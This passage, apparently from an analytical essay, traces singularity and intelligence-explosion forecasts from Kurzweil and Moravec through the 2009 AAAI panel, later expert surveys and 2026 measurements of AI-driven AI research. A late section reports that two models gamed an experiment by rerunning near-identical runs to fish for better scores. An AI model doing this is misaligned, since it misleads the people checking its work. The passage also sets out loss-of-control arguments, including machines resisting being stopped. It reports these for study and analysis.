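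Kurzweil accepted that each method of computing follows an S-curve. He predicted that transistors on flat chips would stop shrinking by 2019, but expected three-dimensional circuits or some other new method to take over, as had happened at least four times before. Moravec similarly pointed out that engineers in the mid-1970s had given detailed reasons why chips could not get much better, but progress then sped up because research laboratories already had solutions.

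These replies show that announcing the end of the trend is risky, but not that there will always be another method. Malthus's sheep breeders had also succeeded every time so far. How much a ceiling matters depends on where it is. If computing per dollar levels off at twice the amount needed to match a brain, the S-curve reaches the brain's level one doubling time later than the exponential would have. If it levels off at half the amount needed, $1,000 will never buy a brain's worth of computing. Kurzweil's 2045 is much more vulnerable to this objection than Moravec's 2030 because it needs about 30 more doublings.

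### Charts of chosen milestones

Kurzweil also supported his law with a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. For each one, he plotted how long ago it happened against the time until the next one, using scales on which each step multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line, which he took as proof of continual acceleration.

A chart like this can produce a straight line without any acceleration. Suppose a historian lists one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap between events is 90% of the time between the earlier event and the present, so the points form a perfect line. A historian in 1700 who chose events in the same way would have got the same line, with the apparent acceleration peaking in 1700. People know more about the recent past and divide it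 more finely, so they may well choose events spaced like this even when progress is steady.

Kurzweil answered that the result did not depend on his choices, because fifteen lists from different authors and reference works showed the same pattern. He also cited Modis, who had merged such lists into 28 milestones. But merging lists removes only the errors that differ between them. If everyone who compiles a list favours recent events, the combined list will too. The chart of computing per dollar is much better evidence, because it measures the same quantity throughout.

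### The sceptics of 2008

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special issue on the singularity. Its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, is openly hostile. The editor, Glenn Zorpette, wrote that "the emperor isn't wearing anything" and suggested that believers chose early dates because they hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. That hope may explain why some people found the dates attractive, but it does not show that the dates were wrong. Zorpette also wrote that people who expected the singularity within 25 years grossly overestimated the speed of progress, but he offered no calculation of his own.

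In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) also objected to applying the growth rate of computer chips to other fields. Chips had improved so regularly partly because manufacturers adopted the trend as a plan and spent vast sums on keeping up with it. One of his examples was a device that lets people send signals directly from the brain to a computer. Its speed had risen from 2 bits per minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts concluded that it would be as fast as speech by 2020. They ignored the intense concentration that each signal required, which faster electronics would not reduce. Another new device could take many more measurements from one drop of blood, but doctors already had more data than they could use.

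Nordmann also denied that technology was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and he thought the inventions of his own lifetime had changed less. Like other charts of milestones, this comparison depended on which inventions were selected, as a reader commented below the article. Another reader noted that a singularity does not require past acceleration. It depends on whether people can build a machine that improves itself, which Nordmann hardly discussed.

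The issue is useful evidence of what informed critics thought shortly before the AAAI panel met, although it was not a survey. IEEE Spectrum invited about half a dozen authors, most of whom had not previously taken a side. Several had more doubts about the timetable than about whether the predictions could come true. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were all confident that a machine would one day be conscious, but much less confident that people then alive could move their minds into one. Brooks (2008) also rejected the idea of a sudden "big bang" in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, because he thought powerful AI was already evolving gradually, together with the people who used it.

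## The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

The contributors to *IEEE Spectrum*'s special issue each gave a personal opinion. In the same year Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of leading AI researchers for a joint one. He chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) quotes Horvitz as saying that AI researchers would have to make some kind of statement sooner or later, because technology enthusiasts and people worried about intelligent machines had become so vocal. In August 2009 Horvitz and Selman reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control.

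### How the panel worked

In the panel's terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes, Horvitz asked the members to consider "the nature and timing of potential AI successes", including machines that match or surpass people. He also asked them to respond to fears about loss of control, separate myths from real possibilities, and discuss what researchers could do in advance to make a good outcome more likely. The terms named Good and Vinge as the sources of the ideas under review.

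The panel had 25 members, including the chairs. They included Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, who worked on machine learning; Sebastian Thrun, a developer of self-driving cars; and Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist. The members split into three subgroups and conferred by email and phone for several months.

| Chair of subgroup | Original title | Subjects in the interim report |
|---|---|---|
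| David McAllester | Pace, concerns, control, guidelines | Intelligence explosion, singularity, loss of control |
| Milind Tambe | Potentially disruptive advances: nature and timing | Privacy, cooperation between people and machines, malicious use |
| David Waltz | Ethical and legal challenges | Liability, high-stakes decisions, machines that simulate feeling |

Tambe's subgroup was supposed to consider when disruptive advances might come. By August its subject had become "shorter-term challenges", and the chairs gave no dates.

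The panel met in person at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February 2009 and names 19 members who attended. The New York Times gave the date as 25 February. AAAI's date is more likely to be right because it accompanies a photograph of the attendees, while the newspaper was writing five months later.

In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, the new technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. They had halted some experiments because of possible hazards, and the meeting led to guidelines under which the work could continue. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they chose the site mainly because it was a fabulous place to reflect, but also because of the 1975 meeting. They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and hoped to produce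 a report as crisp and readable as theirs.

But the chairs added that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had faced a sudden new power and an urgent decision, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its own researchers often found disappointing. AI applications were spreading and programming toolkits were making advanced methods available to more people, but some panellists thought that most of the urgency came from outside the field. The chairs cited Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which was about to become a film, as an example.

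### What the interim report concluded about an explosion

McAllester's subgroup began with popular expectations, which the chairs sorted into utopias and catastrophes. They gave Kurzweil as the main example of a utopian and traced the fear of catastrophe to novels and films in which people lose control of robots. This was an odd way to divide the subject, since Turing, Wiener and Good had raised the problem of control as scientists, and Horvitz had named Good in the terms of reference.

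The panel reviewed earlier writings on an intelligence explosion. It also looked at research on rules for the behaviour of autonomous systems, some of which resembled formal versions of Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. The chairs reported "overall skepticism" among the panel about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems.

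The first of the panel's three recommendations was research on how to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex computer systems, so that they would produce fewer surprises. Verifying a system here means establishing what it can and cannot do before relying on it. Arthur Samuel could not have done this for the checkers program that learned to beat him, and Wiener's worry about fast machines was largely about this problem. Such research is useful whether or not an intelligence explosion ever happens, and the chairs reported a shared sense among the members that it would be valuable.

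The second recommendation had less support. "Some panelists" wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of the forms that accelerating intelligence might take. The chairs expected this technical work to show how likely each form was and what risks it carried.

The panel certainly needed better definitions. The chairs described an explosion as a process in which computers begin designing computers more intelligent than themselves, but they didn't specify how fast or how large the improvements would be. If each generation of machines took thirty years to design a slightly better one, that would fit the description, but nobody would call it an explosion. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the panel doubted that machines would ever design better machines, or only that the improvements would be fast and large.

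The subgroup's third recommendation was to reassure people by telling the public and other organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The subgroup also wanted to teach people what AI could do for them and draw their attention to problems they could act on sooner. The reassurance fits badly with the second recommendation. If researchers still had to define an explosion before they could estimate its likelihood, they were in a weak position to assure anyone that it was low.

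### The nearer dangers

The other two subgroups were more specific. Tambe's looked for "rough edges" where AI already affected society, and its most striking warning was about deliberate misuse. Criminals or hostile governments might build viruses and worms that studied a person or an organisation over a long period, drew conclusions from many sources of data, and then secretly did costly damage. The chairs knew of no such attack, but they wanted work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection to start before there was any evidence of one.

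The subgroup thought AI could help privacy as well as harm it, and recommended more research on services that adapt to users without exposing their data. It also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and hand control back to a person smoothly. These practical proposals also concern control, because a person who takes over from a machine in the middle of a task needs to know what it was doing and why.

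Waltz's subgroup considered machines that would make or advise on decisions about medical treatment or weapons targeting. If such a machine caused harm that nobody had foreseen, existing law might not settle who was liable. The subgroup also discussed machines that appear to care about people while feeling nothing, and asked how confiding in one would affect people. George Eliot had imagined machines that conversed without feeling anything. Horvitz had built an experimental medical system that appeared to care. When a mother told it that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen said it was sorry to hear that. A physician told Horvitz that this was a great idea, because "I have no time for that."

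### The newspaper's version

The public first heard about the discussions on 15 July 2009, at a one-hour session of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The programme entry, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, lists the two chairs and six other panellists, including Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester, whose subgroup had dealt with the intelligence explosion.

Ten days later the *New York Times* published its article, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". It opened by describing researchers who were "impressed and alarmed" by their own progress and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of control. Two days after that, *New Scientist* published "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?", according to the list of press coverage in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*.

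The New York Times article is much calmer than its headline. The researchers agreed that they were a long way from HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*. They generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the Internet, one of Vinge's four routes. They worried about job losses, criminals with convincing synthetic voices, and robots able to kill without a human decision, but hardly about being outsmarted. They thought such robots either existed already or soon would.

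Horvitz was harsher about the enthusiasts than the interim report would be. He told the newspaper that technologists were "replacing religion" and compared their ideas to the Rapture, as *IEEE Spectrum* had done the year before. Mitchell said he had gone to Asilomar optimistic about AI and convinced that Kurzweil was far off in his predictions. The meeting made him want to speak out more, particularly about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting.

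The newspaper had grounds for reporting talk of precautions, because Horvitz said the panel was looking for ways to guide research away from a technological catastrophe. The article suggests, as one example, that some work might take place in a high-security laboratory. In August, however, the chairs proposed no limits on research and left out the threat to jobs, which the newspaper had reported as a legitimate concern. The article is therefore useful as a second account of the meeting, though it is also misleading.

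HackerNoon's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of press coverage, found that the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s. Its example from 2009 is the article about the panel, although most of the panel's members apparently did not share that fear.

### The report as evidence

"Overall skepticism" is Horvitz and Selman's summary of what 25 people thought. They reported no vote, so the number of members who dissented is unknown. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist who had been on the panel, described its findings in her 2015 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. She listed among them "differences of opinion within AI community" about loss of control and about utopian or dystopian futures. Her wording suggests more disagreement than the interim report does, though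 she may have been describing the whole field and not only the panel.

The chairs gave no probabilities either. A member who put the chance of an explosion this century at 10 per cent could have agreed that it was unlikely, and so could a member who put it at one in a million. The two should want very different policies if the possible harm includes human extinction. A date would also have helped, because many people who expect an explosion eventually would have doubted in 2009 that one was near.

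The biggest gap is that the chairs did not set out "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", though they wanted to share it. They came closest when they remarked that progress had been slower than researchers had hoped. Slow progress is a good reason to expect human-level machines later, so it bears on the first of Chalmers's three premises, that there will be machines as intelligent as people. It has little bearing on what such machines would do once they existed, which is the subject of Good's argument and of the other two premises. The chairs recorded no objection from anyone at Asilomar to Good's step from better designers to an intelligence explosion.

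With different members, the panel might have had to address the issue. Kurzweil, Moravec, Solomonoff, Vinge and Yudkowsky were all active at the time, but none was on the panel. Four years later, IJCAI held another discussion, on what would follow if AI research succeeded. *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013) lists the speakers, who included Thrun from the 2009 panel and Anders Sandberg, who had studied models of the singularity at Oxford. Panellists who face someone like Sandberg have to say which step of the argument they reject.

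AI researchers also had professional reasons to be wary of the subject. The field had gone through several "winters", when it lost funding and respect after researchers had promised too much. As a result, according to the report of a later presidential panel (AAAI 2025), AI researchers learned to avoid speculation about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took it over. Alarm could also hurt the field. Paul Berg, who had organised the biologists' meeting in 1975, told the New York Times that scientists should talk to the public before opposition hardened, as it had with genetically modified food.

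This makes the members' agreement weaker evidence than 25 independent judgements would be, though it doesn't show that the panel was wrong. As with Condorcet's judges, people who share training and bad memories are likely to make the same mistakes.

The panel also had good grounds for its view. Its members knew from their own work what AI systems could do in 2009, and none of those systems came close to designing a better version of itself. Earlier forecasts, such as Good's guess of 1978, supported the panel too, since someone who had discounted every such forecast for fifty years would have been right each time. The chairs still treated the question as open, and relayed the request for technical work on what an intelligence explosion would be.

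Selman later described the mood more candidly than the interim report had. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, he recalled a general feeling in 2009 that developments needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside AI, and the panel found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

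### Replies, and a final report that never came

In 2012 the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the chairs' text as Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, with two short replies. In a critical reply, the machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel read the report as reflecting the field's disappointment. He argued that researchers had settled for a narrow idea of AI because the great breakthrough had not come. He thought one might well come fairly soon, and he named "deep machine learning", which passes data through many layers of processing, as a promising approach inspired by the brain.

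Arel wanted researchers to assume that human-level machines were plausible and to ask how long people would have before they could no longer control the machines' development, and whether anyone could keep the technology from hostile groups. He wrote that dismissing such scenarios might one day prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". His reasoning applies even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely, because the panel could not rule one out and preparation would take time.

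Vinge wrote the other reply, which was surprisingly friendly. He did not dispute the scepticism, but picked out the points he agreed with, above all the call for better software and hardware for collaboration. He considered this the most important measure for a good outcome, which fits his preference in 1993 for the route through close links between people and computers. He was recommending collaboration as a way through the singularity, however, while the panel had recommended it as a practical improvement.

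The chairs had called their text an interim report, and in July 2009 the New York Times expected a full one later that year. The 2012 reprint still says that the final report "has not yet been issued". AAAI's page on the panel now offers only the chairs' report, the slides from the July briefing and a link to the newspaper article. Microsoft Research, where Horvitz worked, likewise lists only the interim report from AAAI. The final report, and with it the missing rationale, was almost certainly never published.

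### The One Hundred Year Study and the 2015 letter

Horvitz thought one panel could not deal with so many questions, and early in 2014 he proposed a much longer project to Stanford University. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, began that December. Every five years or so, for at least a century, a new group of experts is to assess the field and its effects on society.

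In the study's founding memo, *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) traced the study to the AAAI panel and listed 18 topics for it, including loss of control. The chairs had said in their 2009 interim report that such outcomes were unlikely. Horvitz now asked whether they were possible, how they might come about, and what research would help people understand an intelligence explosion or a dangerous superintelligence. But he expected the harm from delays in adopting useful AI to continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised, and he listed a shutdown of important research among the possible consequences of public anxiety.

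The first AI100 report, in 2016, largely left out the topic. Grosz and Stone (2018) describe the report's method in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*. Its 17 authors, led by Peter Stone, who had been on the 2009 panel, looked at eight areas of life in North American cities up to 2030, including transport, health care and education. They deliberately gave little weight to views they considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, because they wanted a balanced assessment by people central to the field. But a panel that sets aside the extreme views at the start cannot find out whether one of them is right. Grosz and Stone wrote in 2018 that a general-purpose AI capability "remains science fiction".

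The third report came out in November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists its twelve main conclusions, including that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that even five years earlier, few people had predicted the state of AI in 2026. A new group wrote the report, so the change in the project's conclusions does not show that any panellist changed their mind.

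On balance, the panel also strengthened the case for research on AI safety, which its sceptical members may not have expected. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". The letter named the AAAI panel as an earlier effort of the same kind, and its signatories included Horvitz, Selman and Thomas Dietterich, another panellist. A longer accompanying document on research priorities quoted both the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its request for more research, and cited the request in support of work on keeping control of very capable machines.

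### What the panellists thought later

Selman reported the earliest change of mind in the slides where he described the mood at Asilomar. He wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, because progress seemed to be "accelerating dramatically". His main reason was that machine perception had finally begun to work. Faster progress weakened what may have been the panel's best reason for comfort, the slow pace of the field.

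In her 2015 slides, Grosz also listed among the panel's findings that technical surprises might cause a jump in capabilities, and gave deep learning as the example. The interim report has nothing like this, and deep learning was already famous by 2015. The panel may have made the general point in 2009, with the example added later.

Other members remained unconvinced. In 2015 Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni asked AAAI's elected fellows when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni published the result under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". But three-quarters of the respondents thought superintelligence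 would come at some point, and Etzioni had not asked whether they expected it to be safe.

By 2024 three members of the 2009 panel, Horvitz, Stone and Sheila McIlraith, were calling for safeguards rather than reassurance. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer et al., 2024), which they co-wrote, set out ten priorities for AI research and policy. The tenth was the scrutiny of catastrophic outcomes, including "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". They wanted failsafe designs, constant monitoring, and laws to prevent the deployment of powerful systems that did not meet proper standards.

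Horvitz, McIlraith and Stone did not say that such a loss was likely or mention an intelligence explosion. A person can think an outcome improbable and still want laws to prevent it, as most people do with accidents at nuclear power stations. But the advice had changed since 2009, when the panel's first thought about the public was to explain how unlikely these outcomes were. In 2024 the three wanted governments to act on them.

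Seven members of the 2009 panel, including both chairs, also served on AAAI's next presidential panel, which reported in March 2025. This time, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most intellectual work, had its own chapter. The chapter on ethics and safety, which Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell led, sets out the argument for loss of control that the interim report had left out. It starts from Wiener's problem of giving a machine the right purpose. It adds that a machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays in operation and acquires resources, so people might be unable to stop a machine with the wrong purpose. According to the chapter, this reasoning clashed with academics' general aversion to futuristic speculation, which a good number of leading researchers had recently overcome.

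Horvitz was still discussing the subject at the end of 2025. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) announces a video in which he, Russell and Holger Hoos talk about AGI. This is the first topic in a series based on the 2025 panel's report.

### What larger surveys found

The views of 25 panelists cannot show what thousands of researchers think. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, was the first large survey to ask about the explosion argument itself. They wrote to people who had published at two major machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied, about a fifth. Some of the respondents rated how likely a modern version of Good's argument was to be broadly correct. It held that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast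 within five years.

| Answer | Probability it stood for | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 17% |
| About even | 41–60% | 21% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% |

Half of the respondents thought the argument was more likely wrong than right, and the other half gave it at least a roughly even chance. Taking the midpoint of each answer's range gives an average probability of about 43 per cent. Grace and colleagues repeated the question in later surveys, and in 2023 slightly more than half of the answers were "about even" or higher.

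These figures may be compatible with the panel's "low likelihood", because the survey question was conditional and the panel's judgement was not. Suppose a researcher gives a 20 per cent chance that AI will do nearly all research by 2050, and a 43 per cent chance that an explosion would follow. The chance of both is below 9 per cent, so this researcher could call an explosion by 2050 unlikely. The survey does undermine one reading of the interim report, in which experts had examined Good's argument and found it unconvincing, since the large number of experts later surveyed were about evenly divided.

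Four out of five people in the sample did not reply, and those with strong feelings about the future of AI may have been more willing to. Publishing a paper on machine learning also does not make someone an expert on how research speeds up. The researchers who recently estimated returns to research have thought about that question for much longer, and their results are just as divided.

AAAI's 2025 panel ran a survey that drew 475 respondents. About 67 per cent were academics, 19 per cent worked in corporate research and 53 per cent were in North America. About a fifth were students. The result that drew most attention was that 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. TechSpot reported this as the view of 475 researchers, which probably overstates the number who answered the question, because respondents chose which topics to answer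 questions on. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, for instance, and only 31 per cent answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body.

The 76 per cent figure is also about a method. Someone who thinks that bigger versions of current systems will fall short may still expect a new idea to succeed and accept Good's account of what would happen next. The figure therefore does not change what the earlier surveys showed about the explosion argument. A second result is closer to the concerns of 2009. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77 per cent put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing AGI, while 23 per cent preferred the direct pursuit.

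## How the forecasts compare with events up to December 2026

Some of the older forecasts named years that have now passed, so they can be checked against events. Where possible, each test in the table uses the forecaster's own figures or definition. A forecast counts as not yet due if its date is still in the future, however likely or unlikely it looks.

| Claim | Forecast | Test | Result by December 2026 |
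|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Moravec, 1988: a supercomputer matches the brain by 2010 | 10 trillion instructions per second | Correct, and early |
| Hardware | Moravec, late 1990s: a $1,000 computer does so by about 2030 | 100 trillion instructions per second | Not yet due, but close or already met |
| Hardware | Kurzweil, 2001: $1,000 buys a brain's capacity by about 2023 | 20,000 trillion calculations per second | Failed |
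| Hardware | Solomonoff, 1985: a brain's capacity costs $10,000 in 2025 | He gave no calculation rate | Met on Moravec's figure for the brain, not on Kurzweil's |
| Human-level work | Turing, 1950: machines pass a short conversation test by about 2000 | Judges wrong 30% of the time after five minutes | Failed, but happened about 25 years later |
| Human-level work | Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, before 2001 | Far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity | Did not happen |
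| Human-level work | Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Better than people across most intellectual work | Not yet; the window is still open |
| Human-level work | Kurzweil, 2005: a computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Two-hour conversations with each judge | Not yet due |
| Machines improving machines | Good and Solomonoff: machines take over the design of machines | AI completes the whole cycle without people | Partly under way |
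| Speed of change | Good, 1965: an explosion follows the first ultraintelligent machine | Needs such a machine first | Untested |
| Speed of change | Solomonoff's infinity point in 2036; Kurzweil's singularity in 2045 | Their own dates | Not yet due |
| Speed of change | AAAI panel, 2009: an explosion is unlikely | No date given | None so far |
| Control | Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good: people may lose control | People can no longer correct, stop or direct the machines | Not on a large scale |
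| Control | AAAI panel, 2009: large-scale loss of control is unlikely | No date given | None so far |

### The hardware dates

Supercomputers reached the speed Moravec forecast sooner than he predicted. Japan's Earth Simulator ran at about 36 trillion calculations per second in 2002, and IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 100 trillion in 2005, which also met his higher estimate of the brain's capacity.

Moravec's forecast of a $1,000 computer is harder to judge, because the result depends on what counts as an instruction. In early 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5080 graphics card at $999. By Nvidia's figures, it does about 56 trillion ordinary calculations per second, and up to 1,800 trillion of the simplest kind used in neural networks. The card needs a computer around it, which costs extra, but $1,000 still bought between about half and many times the computing power he required, five years before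 his date.

The same card falls short of Kurzweil's figure for the brain by a factor of about 350 in ordinary calculations, or 11 on the most generous count. Kurzweil had argued that even a large error about the brain would hardly change his dates, but the error here is in his forecast of how many calculations $1,000 would buy in 2023. He expected that number to grow faster than it did.

Vinge had said that if he was wrong, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Single processors did stop getting much faster around 2005 because they ran too hot, so manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead. Neural networks could easily use the extra processors, although most programs could not, so hardware progress continued for AI.

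Accurate hardware forecasts were poor guides to when machines would think. For at least fifteen years after supercomputers reached Moravec's figure, nobody could make one do the work of an ordinary office employee. The critics who said software was the main obstacle were right about those years.

### Human-level work

Good's date was wrong, and even in December 2026 no machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. His description of the machine was much more accurate. He envisioned a very large neural network that would learn by reward and punishment and be highly skilled with language, which is a fair description of today's leading systems, apart from the tiny radio transmitters he included. Making such a network work took decades longer than he expected.

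*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a clear result on Turing's conversation test. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil cited a harder version of the test in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029. Their rules give each of three judges two hours with every candidate. A machine that fools judges for five minutes may not fool them for two hours, so the 2025 result does not settle the bet.

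How well Vinge's window fits events depends on what counts as greater-than-human intelligence. If surpassing humans in one field is enough, the window opened too late, since Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion eight years earlier. His forecast makes sense only if he meant a broad range of work, and the machines of 2026 are very uneven across that range. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of the six led its index of AI capabilities.

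Solomonoff's example required hardware to be cheap enough in 2025 and machines to be able to do a computer scientist's job by then. The hardware was probably cheap enough, but the machines could not do the job, so his eleven-year countdown to 2036 did not start on time. By his equations, a later start would make the countdown shorter.

### How much to trust people who predict AI

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined whether such forecasts deserve trust. It drew on 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates varied widely and did not converge over time. More than a third fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction, near enough to seem important but too far off to check soon.

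Armstrong and colleagues also mistakenly reported that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. The research group AI Impacts later traced the error to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had argued for their predictions, not whether they were experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was a mistake.

Research on judgement in general gives a better reason to doubt experts. People become good at forecasting when they make many similar predictions and soon learn the results, and expertise in building AI systems does not replace that practice. A weather forecaster learns the result the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait thirty years.

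Armstrong and colleagues then studied five famous cases. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference was badly wrong about how quickly the work would progress, even though it came from leading scientists with a definite plan and should have been the most reliable forecast of its day. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whom many in the field disliked, understood the difficulties much better, so nobody could have identified the better forecaster by credentials.

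Volunteers assessed 172 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009. They rated about 42 per cent as true or mostly true, a respectable score for detailed claims ten years ahead. Kurzweil had marked 86 per cent of a similar list as correct, so his own marks are not a reliable guide to his record.

The study recommends trusting explicit models more than judgement alone, and testing a model by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. The steady fall in the price of computing passes this test fairly well, because it would probably have happened in many different histories, so long as they had industrial economies and competing manufacturers. A pattern drawn from a few major turning points does badly, because farming could easily have begun thousands of years earlier or later, and industry hundreds. This fits the results in the table, where forecasts of computing power did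 better than forecasts of what machines would do with it.

Forecasters can also expect too little progress, as some did in 2026, so past optimism is not a safe reason to add decades to every new forecast.

### How much AI research AI does

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of the work of building AI they give to AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced several such measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports the main figures. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. People and AI collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the research, and Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

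Part of the rise from 1 to 26 per cent in five months may be due to how the scale works. It sorts tasks into categories by how much the AI contributes, so if many tasks were just below the threshold between helping and leading, a modest improvement could move them all above it at once.

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more code does not necessarily mean more progress.

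Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it a program that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the program run faster without changing what it does. In May 2025 the best model made the program about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is a small part of Good's loop, because a machine is improving the process that makes machines. People still chose the goal and the measure of success, and Anthropic says that choosing goals is Claude's main remaining weakness.

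Outside researchers have tested the harder case, in which the AI must also come up with the idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol's best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

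Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeatedly running nearly identical experiments, so that luck would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to do well. A person therefore had to check everything. Misleading results matter more in a self-improvement loop than in a single project, because each generation of machines would build on the false results of the one before.

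The comparison is somewhat unfair to the machines because the human method worked well enough to publish, and most human attempts at a new training method fail too. A typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours might also have scored close to zero. The experiment shows that the models could not match a recent human success, but it does not show how they compare with an average researcher.

In July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own answer to someone else's. Still, the study covers a part of research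 that most tests miss because, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains, those tests use narrow tasks with results that are easy to check.

Despite these failures, AI may already be speeding up research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (the range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times). "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for AI that builds its own successors. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

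Some forecasters had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Most of the tests have clear right answers, which is where AI does best. Readers also cannot check much of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

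### Why great theorems are not yet an explosion

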